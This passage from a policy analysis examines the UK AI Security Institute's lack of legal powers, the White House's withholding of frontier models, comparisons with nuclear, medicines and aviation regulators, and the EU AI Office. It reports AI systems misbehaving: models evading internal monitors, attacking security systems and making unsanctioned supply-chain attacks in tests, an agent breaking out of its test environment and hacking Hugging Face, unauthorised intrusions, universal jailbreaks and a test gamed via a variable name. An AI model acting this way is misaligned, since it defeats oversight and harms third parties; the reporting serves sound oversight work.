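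Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the earlier withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and said AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. If he is right, a review that keeps AISI out until after launch leaves pre-launch testing to the institute with less capacity.

The companies offered little explanation. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, publicly acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model.

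### Whether Anthropic refused twice

The claim that Anthropic turned AISI down twice in a month comes from Kelly's 25 September article, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026). Three days earlier, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly took Politico's report to mean that the White House had asked both firms to withhold these models, and counted Opus 5.5 as Anthropic's second refusal.

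The evidence for a second refusal is weak. Kelly asked both companies for confirmation and had no response by publication. The article's headline was that they "could" withhold models, a weaker claim than the one in its text. Stan names only Mythos 5.1 as a model that Anthropic had already withheld. These reports therefore establish only one withheld model, though AISI may well not have received Opus 5.5 either.

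"Declined" may also be the wrong word, because if Anthropic was complying with a government request, the decision was only partly its own. Stan repeats Politico's cautious wording that the company appeared to have agreed so far.

### When the request began, and when it ended

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed its position. It said Narayan had lobbied behind the scenes and AISI had regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). Politico had named only Anthropic and OpenAI. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026).

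On 12 October, the UK government confirmed in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that AISI's scientists were evaluating "the latest generation of advanced AI models" after work with developers and the US government. It did not name the models or say whether the companies had already released them, so it remains unclear from the statement whether AISI had received Mythos 5.1.

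Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that the White House restored access after 17 days. The 17 days are the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports, and the interruption was probably longer.

Stan gives no date for the request. Butcher places it in September and writes that it prompted Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. But Anthropic launched that model on 1 September, so both statements can be true only if the White House made the request that day. More likely, the request came earlier, or Anthropic already knew what the administration wanted.

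There are signs of a similar policy from June:

- An executive order that month provided for a "voluntary" preview of certain models by the US government before any other trusted partner, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from a British defence think tank. A classified threshold determines which models count.
- The National Cyber Director's office and the White House science office asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).
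- By mid-July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, as Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, reported.

AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release in early September, which is the main evidence against a complete ban on sharing from June onwards. US agencies may have finished testing the model by then, in which case OpenAI could have shared it without breaking a rule that US agencies go first.

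The general policy that the US reviews models first probably dates from June, and the White House had probably applied it to AISI by the launch of Mythos 5.1. The interruption lasted an estimated 40 days, counting from that launch to the Telegraph's report, but AISI might have regained access before the newspaper found out.

The interruption affected new models, but AISI's other work continued. On 28 September, four days after Politico's story, AISI published a new evaluation of GPT-6 Astra, a model it had already received.

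### Dependence on Washington

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) had already warned in July 2026 that it was unclear whether, and on what terms, Britain would have access to the most advanced AI. After the Mythos 5.1 report, Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change wrote that the case was only the beginning. McBride argued that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and may see a British-led network of institutes as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. McBride called any British AI strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious".

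The opposite view is that the relationship held up, since Washington changed its position within weeks of Britain's objection. The two countries' institutes had published a joint evaluation of Kimi K3, a rival to the leading American models, as recently as July. In November OpenAI gave AISI GPT-6.2 Astra before release. The White House could have left the request in place if it had wanted to end AISI's role.

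Both views are partly right. The quick reversal is good evidence that Britain has influence in Washington, but it doesn't show that the companies would share a model against Washington's wishes. Narayan had to win over the US government before AISI could count on early access again. Reuters read the reversal as a softening of the American stance on international safety work, but that stance could harden again just as quickly.

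The influence also depends on individuals and politics. A minister got the result by lobbying, while Burnham was promising to use Britain's G20 presidency to seek common safety standards and President Trump wanted developers largely to police themselves. The outcome might differ with another minister or a worse quarrel over trade or regulation. Preston Byrne, an American lawyer, has already argued that Britain might get American software earlier if it regulated online speech less.

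The reversal shows that AISI needs permission to test an American model from both the developer and, in practice, the White House. In 2023, ministers planned only for needing the developer's permission. A single case is little evidence of how often such reversals will happen.

### Whether a British law would have changed the outcome

Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute that relies on voluntary testing "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing compulsory. Ministers have since discussed legal powers. Whether such powers would have helped in September depends on what the law would have required and how far the US government was prepared to go.

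Parliament's main leverage over a foreign company is access to the British market. A law could bar developers from offering a frontier model in Britain until AISI had tested it. Such a law might have worked for Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, because the White House had made a request, and a company with a legal duty in Britain would have had a strong reason to ask for an exception. But if the White House had refused, the company could have launched in America and delayed the British release.

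Mythos 5.1 is a harder case because Anthropic offered it only to American organisations, so a law about the British market would not have applied to it. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover for failing to provide a model for evaluation. But in *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, the law firm CMS similarly questions whether the EU has any authority over a Mythos model with such limited distribution.

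The EU fared no better than Britain in September. Its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing the older Mythos 5 only after months of talks, and still had no access to Mythos 5.1. This suggests that belonging to a large market with AI legislation was not enough to get the newest model quickly. It doesn't properly test the Commission's power to fine, because ENISA is a separate agency.

Parliament could write a broader law covering any frontier developer with an office or staff in Britain, even if it didn't sell the model there. Courts could then fine the British part of the business. Such a law would reach Google DeepMind most easily, because its headquarters are in London. The threat would be weaker for a developer that keeps its models on American servers and has a small British office, and the company could respond by moving its staff out of Britain.

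British law cannot exempt a company from American law. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to cut off foreign users of two Anthropic models. If it used them to block a transfer to AISI that British law required, the developer would have to choose which country's penalties to face, and an American company would almost certainly obey the American order. A British power to compel access would help most with a reluctant developer, somewhat against an informal White House request, and little against a binding US ban.

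An agreement between the two governments would address that last problem more directly. The institutes' 2024 partnership already included sharing access to models, but it did not prevent the interruption. A stronger agreement could guarantee AISI a minimum number of days to test a model before release, at the same time as the American review. The US could still withdraw, but it would have to do so openly, so Britain would not have to find out by failing to receive a model.

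## What happens when a test finds a danger: the UK institute beside medicines, aviation and nuclear regulators

Suppose a developer gives AISI a new model two weeks before its announced launch date. AISI's testers find a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past the model's safeguards that works on many forbidden requests. When they use it, the model gives competent help with making a biological weapon.

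Makers of reactors, medicines and aircraft can discover dangers as serious as those found in AI, and just as late, but British law lets a regulator stop the launch in those industries. When the UK government founded AISI, it suggested ways for companies and the public to report AI's dangers, and noted that nuclear power and food safety already had well-established processes for this.

### What AISI can do in the two weeks

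AISI would check that the jailbreak works reliably, then send the developer the details. The developer could retrain the model, add a filter, restrict the launch to vetted customers, postpone it, or go ahead as planned. AISI can test any attempted fix that arrives in time.

AISI can also tell ministers, who can call the company's chief executive, warn the police and health services, or ask the US government for help. But ministers can't order the company to wait. According to *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, Britain has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. The committee warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when a company and a public body disagree about whether a model is safe.

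AISI's remaining option is to publish its finding. If it described the jailbreak before the developer had fixed it, it would help anyone who wanted to misuse the model. A vaguer warning would be safer, but the developer could still launch the model and might be slower to share its next one with AISI.

The developer therefore decides, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated "Critical" for cyber capability under its own rules. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. It then concluded that they reduced the risk of severe harm enough for release. Two days later it launched the model, while acknowledging in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to try.

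The delay probably cost OpenAI money, and it shows that a developer can hold back without a legal order. But OpenAI itself set the threshold, judged the evidence and decided when to end the delay.

### What developers have done with AISI's findings

Developers usually try to fix what AISI finds. In March 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic had dealt with "a large number" of vulnerabilities before release, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Narayan did not say how many were serious or how many the companies had fixed completely.

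OpenAI wrote in 2025 that AISI had sent it more than a dozen reports on the biological safeguards of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, and that some had led to engineering fixes. Anthropic wrote that one universal jailbreak had led it to restructure its safeguards, because patching that attack alone would not have been enough.

Two later cases are less reassuring. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI's experts developed a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for the test. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking whether the final version worked, as Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* also reports.

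GPT-5.6, which OpenAI launched in July 2026, is the closest documented case to the example. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes several rounds of testing in which AISI reported jailbreaks and the company improved the system. AISI had unusually good access and could read the reasoning of the program that monitored conversations, see the exact wording of its rules, and watch in real time how it classified each request. In every round, AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks such as finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them.

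Before launch, OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks that AISI had reported. AISI expected more testing to find similar ones. OpenAI launched anyway and committed to further testing with AISI.

OpenAI argued that an attacker would have to get past several other barriers before doing severe harm, and that wide access would help defenders repair their systems. It would therefore be unfair to say the company ignored the warning, and its argument may have been right. But no public body had to agree before the launch, and AISI's expectation of more jailbreaks had no legal effect.

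A rule against releasing any model with a known type of weakness wouldn't work either. The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that testers have found vulnerabilities in every system they have examined, so the rule would have kept all those systems off the market. The effort needed to break a system is more informative. AISI found a 40-fold difference between two models released six months apart in the expert effort needed for some kinds of malicious request.

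AISI and a developer can also get different results for the same model. OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model. In one OpenAI test, which tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their assigned task, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs and Astra never did. On 28 September, 25 days after Astra's launch, AISI published simulations in which Astra made unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people's systems rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both results can be true because the tests tempted Astra to do different things. But in a regulated industry, an official would have had to decide whether the worse result justified restricting the product.

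The Labour MP Anneliese Dodds told the Commons that AISI's pre-release analysis did not stop the chatbot Grok from producing over 3 million sexualised images, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. This is weak evidence that a developer ignored AISI, since Dodds did not claim that AISI had tested that version of Grok or warned about the images. AISI may just as well have lacked access to the model or chosen different tests.

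### The same discovery at a nuclear site

Suppose a company is two weeks from starting up a new reactor, and its engineers discover that a single fault can disable the automatic shutdown system.

Under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, nobody may operate a reactor without a site licence. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) grants these licences and attaches 36 standard conditions to them. Condition 21 lets ONR divide the commissioning of a new plant into stages and forbid the operator to start the next stage without ONR's consent. In the example, ONR would withhold consent. The company would have to repair the shutdown system and persuade ONR that the repair worked, however long that took.

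If the reactor were already running, ONR could use condition 31 to order a shutdown, and the operator could not restart without permission. Condition 7 requires operators to report and investigate incidents. The Energy Act 2013 gives inspectors the right to enter sites, demand information and prohibit dangerous work.

In the UK, the operator of a nuclear reactor has to show that it is safe to run. In March 2018, the energy company EDF shut down Reactor 3 at Hunterston B in Scotland to inspect cracks in its graphite core, and found more than it had expected. The reactor stayed off until August 2020, when the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) accepted EDF's argument that it could still run and shut down safely. ONR did not have to prove that the cracks would cause an accident.

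ONR can also act on a weakness that nobody is known to have exploited. It prosecuted Sellafield, which runs Britain's largest nuclear site, over cyber security failures. In October 2024 a court fined the company £332,500, although ONR had found no evidence that anyone had exploited them.

Nuclear licensing covers the site and the work done there, including work before the company sells any electricity. Some dangers of AI also arise before release. A jailbreak mostly matters once outsiders can use a model, but loss of control could start on the developer's own computers. OpenAI has acknowledged that the risk of a model taking unauthorised actions also applies to internal development. A law modelled on nuclear licensing could cover that period, unlike one that only controlled sales.

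### The same discovery in a medicine

The nearest match among medicines is an opioid painkiller tablet meant to be impossible to crush and inject. Two weeks before the company hopes to start selling it, a laboratory finds an easy way to crush it.

The Human Medicines Regulations 2012 prohibit the sale of a medicine without a marketing authorisation. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) grants one only if the applicant has shown that the medicine works, its quality is acceptable, and its benefits outweigh its risks. The MHRA could refuse to authorise the opioid, ask for more evidence, or attach conditions. It might still authorise it for patients in severe pain, with tighter limits on prescribing.

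That last possibility makes medicines a useful comparison, because regulators regularly approve products that can kill people. They weigh the danger against the benefit for a particular group of patients, and revise their decision if the evidence changes. Companies must report serious suspected side effects within 15 days, and MHRA can suspend or revoke an authorisation. In March 2023 it withdrew cough medicines containing pholcodine, and pharmacies had to send back their stock. Evidence had linked the drug to severe allergic reactions in people who later had a general anaesthetic, a risk that outweighed the benefit of relieving a cough.

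British drug regulation began with a body rather like AISI. After thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects, ministers set up the Committee on Safety of Drugs in 1963. It had no legal powers, but the drug industry's trade associations promised that their members would not test a new drug on patients or sell it against the committee's advice. Parliament passed the Medicines Act in 1968, and a statutory licensing system replaced the committee in 1971.

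So a voluntary system can work for several years, and Britain did not need a perfect science of drug testing to make the system compulsory. But even under the voluntary system, drug companies had promised to follow the committee's advice. AISI has no such promise from AI developers, who have agreed only to cooperate on testing.

### The same discovery in an aircraft

An aircraft manufacturer is two weeks from its first delivery when a test shows that one faulty sensor can make the flight-control software push the nose down.

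The manufacturer needs a type certificate, which approves the design, from the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA). The CAA issues it under Regulation 748/2012, an EU law that Britain kept after leaving the EU. Each aircraft built to the design also needs its own certificate of airworthiness. The CAA can withhold the type certificate until the manufacturer has corrected the software. If it has already issued the certificate, it can suspend it or issue an airworthiness directive that requires owners to make a repair before they fly again.

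Under the Air Navigation Order 2016, the CAA can also stop an aircraft from flying. Another law that Britain kept, Regulation 376/2014, requires airlines, manufacturers and pilots to report certain safety problems within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt. AISI has no comparable reporting system. It learns about incidents inside AI companies if they choose to tell it or the news becomes public.

In all three industries, the company needs permission before it can start. An unresolved danger therefore delays the launch even if the regulator does nothing. An AI developer can launch unless someone stops it, so the same two weeks of uncertainty do not delay the release. Giving ministers an emergency power to halt a model would only partly solve this problem, because they would still have to act before the deadline and justify the order with whatever evidence they had by then.

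### Accident investigators

The Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) may be a closer model for AISI than any of these regulators. It finds out why accidents and serious incidents happened, without assigning blame or legal liability. It can't fine an airline, ground an aircraft or withdraw a certificate. It is also part of the Department for Transport.

Unlike AISI, the Air Accidents Investigation Branch has legal rights to evidence. Regulation 996/2010, which the UK kept from EU law, and British regulations from 2018 give its inspectors immediate access to wreckage and flight recorders. Inspectors can demand records from the airline, the manufacturer and the regulator, and can require witnesses to answer questions. Obstructing an inspector is an offence. Anyone involved who knows about an accident must report it without delay.

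The law also requires the AAIB to investigate serious accidents and publish a report, within a year if possible. It can make recommendations at any stage, and whoever receives one has 90 days to explain what they will do about it, or why they will do nothing. While it investigates, the AAIB must not take instructions from anybody, including the minister whose department it belongs to.

Recommendations from the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) can lead to compulsory changes. In January 2008 a British Airways Boeing 777 lost engine power and landed short of the runway at Heathrow. The AAIB traced the problem to ice blocking the fuel flow and recommended a redesign of the part where the ice collected. Rolls-Royce, which made the engines, redesigned the part, and aviation regulators made airlines fit the new version.

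If AISI had similar rights, it could demand the model in the example, along with the developer's own test results and records of earlier incidents. It would have to report its finding, and the developer would have to reply in writing. The developer could still launch, but would have to put its reasons on record before anyone came to harm. Ministers could also keep AISI in the Cabinet Office, since the AAIB is part of a department and still has legal powers and protection from instructions.

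The comparison has weaknesses. The AAIB normally investigates after something has gone wrong, while AISI tries to find the danger first. A detailed report on a jailbreak could help people repeat it, which is rarely true of a crash report, so AISI would need to withhold some details until the developer had fixed the problem. The AAIB also works alongside the CAA, which can turn a recommendation into an order, while AISI would have no regulator to enforce its recommendations to companies.

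### The powers side by side

The table compares the bodies' legal powers. In the fines column, "courts" means the body can bring or support a prosecution, and a court then sets the fine.

| Body | Compel information | Enter and inspect | Approve in advance | Attach conditions | Halt | Recall | Require incident reports | Fine | Protection from ministers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | No | No | No | No | No | No | No | No | None in law |
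| ONR | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not applicable, but can shut down a running plant | Yes | Courts | Strong: a separate statutory body, and ministers cannot direct most individual decisions |
| MHRA | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Courts | Weak: an agency of the health department |
| CAA | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Can ground aircraft or order repairs | Yes | Courts | Fairly strong: a separate statutory body, but ministers appoint its chair and can give some directions |
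| AAIB | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No | Yes | No, though courts can punish obstruction | Mixed: part of a department, but free from instructions on investigations |

MHRA has almost every power in the table but little formal independence. It is an executive agency of the Department of Health and Social Care, and the 2012 Regulations give the licensing power to ministers, on whose behalf MHRA exercises it. In practice, it is risky for a minister to interfere, because expert committees advise on difficult cases and companies can challenge decisions in court. These checks come from procedure and habit more than from the agency's legal form.

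AISI's power is therefore a separate question from its independence. If Parliament gave AISI the power to stop a release and changed nothing else, ministers would gain influence over which models reached the market. They might hesitate to block a model made by a company that had just promised to build data centres in Britain, or they might be harsher on a company they disliked. AISI's findings could also come under more political pressure, because they would have larger consequences.

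Separate legal status gives a body only partial protection from political direction. The Competition and Markets Authority is a statutory body with strong powers, yet ministers replaced its chair in January 2025 because they wanted it to do more for economic growth.

### How a regulator with full powers failed: the Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had every power it needed over the Boeing 737 MAX. It could demand information, refuse a certificate and ground the aircraft. It certified the MAX in March 2017. One MAX crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

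Both crashes involved software called MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down automatically in certain conditions. It relied on a single sensor at a time, so one faulty reading could set it off repeatedly. During development Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful, and key FAA officials did not fully understand the change.

One reason was that the FAA let Boeing employees check compliance on its behalf, as American law allows. According to the US Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA first delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. A little over 40 FAA staff oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees who did this work.

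A test had revealed the danger in 2012, when a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond after MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result "catastrophic". The US House transportation committee reported in 2020 that at least four of the Boeing employees authorised to represent the FAA had known about this, but it found no evidence that any of them had told the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of Boeing's FAA representatives had reported feeling potential undue pressure at work.

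The FAA had a second chance to act after the first crash, when its own analysts estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not fix the software. The FAA warned pilots but let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on a fix. The second crash came about three months after the estimate.

So legal powers did not help when the important result stayed inside the company, or when the FAA had a frightening estimate and decided to wait. An AI regulator could fail in the same ways. It would depend on developers for most of its evidence, just as AISI depended on OpenAI to explain how GPT-5.6's safeguards worked. As the number of models grew, it would be tempted to let companies do more of their own testing.

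AISI has one advantage over the FAA of 2017, in that its own staff break the safeguards and see the results. This direct testing is worth protecting if AISI becomes a regulator, because a body that spent most of its time checking companies' paperwork could have more authority than AISI has now but know less about the models.

Delegation is still hard to avoid. British aviation law also lets approved companies certify some of their own design work, because no public body could afford to repeat every test. The practical safeguard is to have the regulator's own staff assess the most serious dangers, and to require companies to report alarming results no matter who finds them.

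### Objections to the comparison

AI has no agreed thresholds for acceptable risk like those in aviation and nuclear power. Aviation regulators expect a failure that would destroy an aircraft to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's principles say that the yearly risk of an accident killing someone outside the site should not exceed one in 10,000, and inspectors normally stop asking for improvements once it falls below one in a million. Nobody can calculate such a figure for a jailbreak, because it would depend on how many people wanted to build a weapon, how many would find the jailbreak, and what else they would need.

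AI companies set their own thresholds instead. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes three new biology tests and writes for each that setting a threshold is "difficult". It based its provisional thresholds on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and in one case also on some measured results. An American proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), notes that nuclear facilities have hazard categories with matching safeguards, while AI has no equivalent. It calls for government agencies to publish a common scale within six months.

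This is a good argument against copying nuclear regulation directly, but a weaker one against having a regulator. The MHRA has no single numerical threshold for an acceptable drug. It judges each one, publishes its reasons and can be wrong. Companies already make this kind of judgement about AI models, since they launch a model only after deciding that the remaining risk is acceptable. The lack of thresholds doesn't make them better placed to decide, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argues that the government should decide which risks society accepts and answer to Parliament for it.

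**AI tests are still immature.** Aviation engineers have decades of crash data, while AI testers often retire a test within a year or two. OpenAI dropped two of its cyber tests because its models had become too good at them. It also retired a biology test after finding that some versions of a model had worked out a hidden detail of the task from a variable's name. Testing can also be dangerous. In AISI's own cyber tests, AI agents took unauthorised actions. It would be uncomfortable to give the institute the power to halt other people's products so soon after it failed to contain AI agents in its own laboratory.

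Imperfect tests can't certify that a model is safe, but a regulator needs only to show that a jailbreak works in order to act on it. In the example, AISI would have the model's answers, and weapons experts could judge whether they were correct. Neither AISI nor the developer would know how likely anyone is to use the jailbreak. This is a stronger argument for a power to delay a release after a serious finding than for certifying every model.

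Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) goes further and calls for compulsory government testing of the most advanced models before release, to standards set by governments. Microsoft argues that governments can build on methods that companies and others have already developed. Its support is significant because it develops and sells AI, although a firm of its size could also afford such testing more easily than a small competitor.

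Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, so a British order might have little effect on them, but other British regulators routinely deal with foreign companies. The MHRA requires authorisation for medicines made abroad. On 12 March 2019, two days after the second Boeing 737 MAX crash, the CAA banned the aircraft from British airspace without needing American permission, a day before the FAA grounded it.

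An aircraft must enter British airspace to carry passengers there, but someone in Britain can reach a model on an American server through a virtual private network that hides their location. Fines are an alternative, and under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom can fine companies up to £18 million or 10% of their global revenue, whichever is greater, as the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *DSIT annual report and accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026) partly sets out. But 4chan, an American message board, refused to pay a £20,000 fine that Ofcom imposed in October 2025. A large AI developer with offices and business customers in Britain would have much more to lose than 4chan.

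A British ban on a model also wouldn't protect Britain from users in other countries, who could still use the jailbreak to design a weapon or attack British computers. The CAA's ban, by contrast, kept the MAX away from people in Britain.

The MHRA can recall tablets from pharmacies, but once a developer publishes an open-weight model, anyone can keep a copy and remove its safeguards, and neither a recall nor a fine can get the copies back. The committee of MPs noted that Chinese developers are producing more and more of these models.

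If a model stays on the developer's servers, the company can change it or switch it off for everyone within hours, which is faster than a drug recall. The US government shut down access to Claude Fable 5 days after its launch because of an alleged jailbreak, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. A power to halt use after release could be quite effective for such models, though it would not stop anyone who had already got what they wanted from the model.

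Nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released, which is a reason for stricter checks beforehand. Nuclear regulation works on the same principle, because nobody can recall radioactive material once it escapes. Britain could apply such checks to developers within its jurisdiction, but it could do very little about a model that a Chinese company published, beyond testing it quickly and helping potential victims prepare.

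## AI authorities that do have legal powers: the EU AI Office and US export controls

Two governments can already force an AI developer to act. The European Commission enforces the EU's AI Act through its AI Office, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models and fine companies. The United States has no comparable law, but in June 2026 its Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive technology abroad, to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

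### What the AI Act allows

The Act covers any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. All of these companies must document their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives examples of these risks, including cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical and biological incidents. The examples overlap heavily with AISI's work.

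The Commission's powers become more severe from one article to the next:

- Article 91 lets it request a developer's documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance.
- Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model if that information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. It must first consult the AI Board, a committee of member states, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*.
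- Article 93 lets the Commission request that a developer comply with the Act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model.
- Article 101 lets it fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The Commission can fine a developer that ignores a request made under Article 93, refuses access to a model or gives misleading information. For any company with a turnover above €500 million, the maximum fine is 3% of turnover, well below the 10% that Ofcom can impose under Britain's Online Safety Act.

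In July 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) set out what access to a model means. The Commission can ask for the model's source code, its weights (the numbers that training produces) and the computers that run it. It can ask for everything that the developer's own employees can reach, and set a deadline. It can also make the company switch off any logging that would record what the testers do. Otherwise, the developer might learn from watching the tests how to make its next model pass them.

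AISI sometimes gets very good access too, as it did with GPT-5.6's safeguards, but only when the developer agrees.

### Whether the Commission could stop a launch

The AI Act doesn't require a developer to get permission before releasing a general-purpose model. If the Office learned two weeks before a launch that a jailbreak could make the model help with a biological weapon, the launch would go ahead unless the Commission intervened.

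The July rules let the Commission order urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. There must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and the Commission must have initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act.

The second condition could be a problem because a jailbreak is not in itself a breach, since testers find one in almost every model. The Commission would have to argue that the developer had failed in its duty to assess and reduce the risk, which would be easier if the developer had seen the finding and ignored it. A developer might also challenge the power in court, because it appears in the Commission's procedural rules but not in the Act's list of measures.

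Before the Commission can fine a developer, it must share its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The developer can see the documents behind those findings, and its outside lawyers and technical experts can see most of the file without redactions. If fined, the developer can appeal to the EU's courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

### Enforcement began on time

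The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, as scheduled. The Act's duties had applied to developers for a year by then, but the Commission could not yet fine them. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

The date had looked less certain because the EU was amending the Act. The amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July. They postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into regulated products (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). They also banned, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent.

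The changes left Articles 91 to 93 alone and gave the AI Office more power elsewhere. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) makes the Office the only enforcer for most AI systems that a company builds on its own model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. For these systems, officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal offices. The Office can also recover its enforcement costs from companies that break the rules.

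These inspection powers cover products such as chatbots but not the underlying models, and they apply only within the EU. American developers do most of their training and testing in the United States, so an inspector in Europe might find little relevant evidence.

### What the Commission has used so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August and asked developers of systemic-risk models additional questions, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU.

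The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, described the questions in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked developers how they prevent people, or an AI, from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with the evaluators' advice, and how they monitor use after release. Separately, it asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Some leading developers received no safety request because, Virkkunen said, the Commission was already in close dialogue with them.

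The letters were titled "Simple request for information", which is a mild first step. If a developer doesn't reply, the Commission can send another request and then impose a fine.

In the summer, an OpenAI agent broke out of its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models and data. An Anthropic model also got into the systems of three other organisations without permission. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told developers to "get their house in order" and said that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

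A month later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reported that the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen confirmed in a speech that the Office had sent requests about security, outside evaluation and monitoring, but didn't name the companies.

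It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. It exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and lawyers told of the investigation have argued that this exemption covers the escapes. The exemption is weaker if the agent ran on a model that was already on sale, because its developer then had continuing duties to keep it secure and reduce its risks. If the company had never released the model, the lawyers may well be right, and the Act would then not cover some of the most worrying cases of loss of control.

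The only powers the Commission is known to have used are therefore its powers to request information. It has not announced a compulsory evaluation, a fine or a recall under these rules. Four months is a short time for EU enforcement, so this is little evidence of whether the Commission would use the stronger powers against a company that resisted.

### How independent the AI Office is

The AI Office has no legal existence separate from the European Commission. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 92* quotes a definition of the Office as a "function" of the Commission, under which references to the Office in the Act mean the Commission. Commissioners, who are politicians, would make the final decision on a recall.

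This resembles AISI's position in the Cabinet Office, but a single national leader has less control over the Commission. The EU's treaties forbid commissioners from taking instructions from any government.

Outside pressure is a bigger worry. The Commission negotiates the EU's trade deals, so if it fined an American developer, it would also have to deal with the White House's response. Fortune (2026) notes that President Trump has resented recent EU fines on American technology companies. *Enforcement spotlight* (2025), from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, had already concluded that pressure through trade negotiations was changing the EU's priorities in enforcing its digital laws. No public evidence shows this happening with the AI Act, but a large fine would be a stronger test.

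A Scientific Panel of 60 outside experts provides some counterweight. Its members, who include Yoshua Bengio and Miles Brundage, serve renewable two-year terms in a personal capacity. According to the European Commission, the panel met on 9 October to discuss loss-of-control incidents. It can formally alert the AI Office to a systemic risk, which gives the Office grounds to evaluate a model. An alert would make it harder for commissioners to say they didn't know about a risk, but they could still decide to do nothing.

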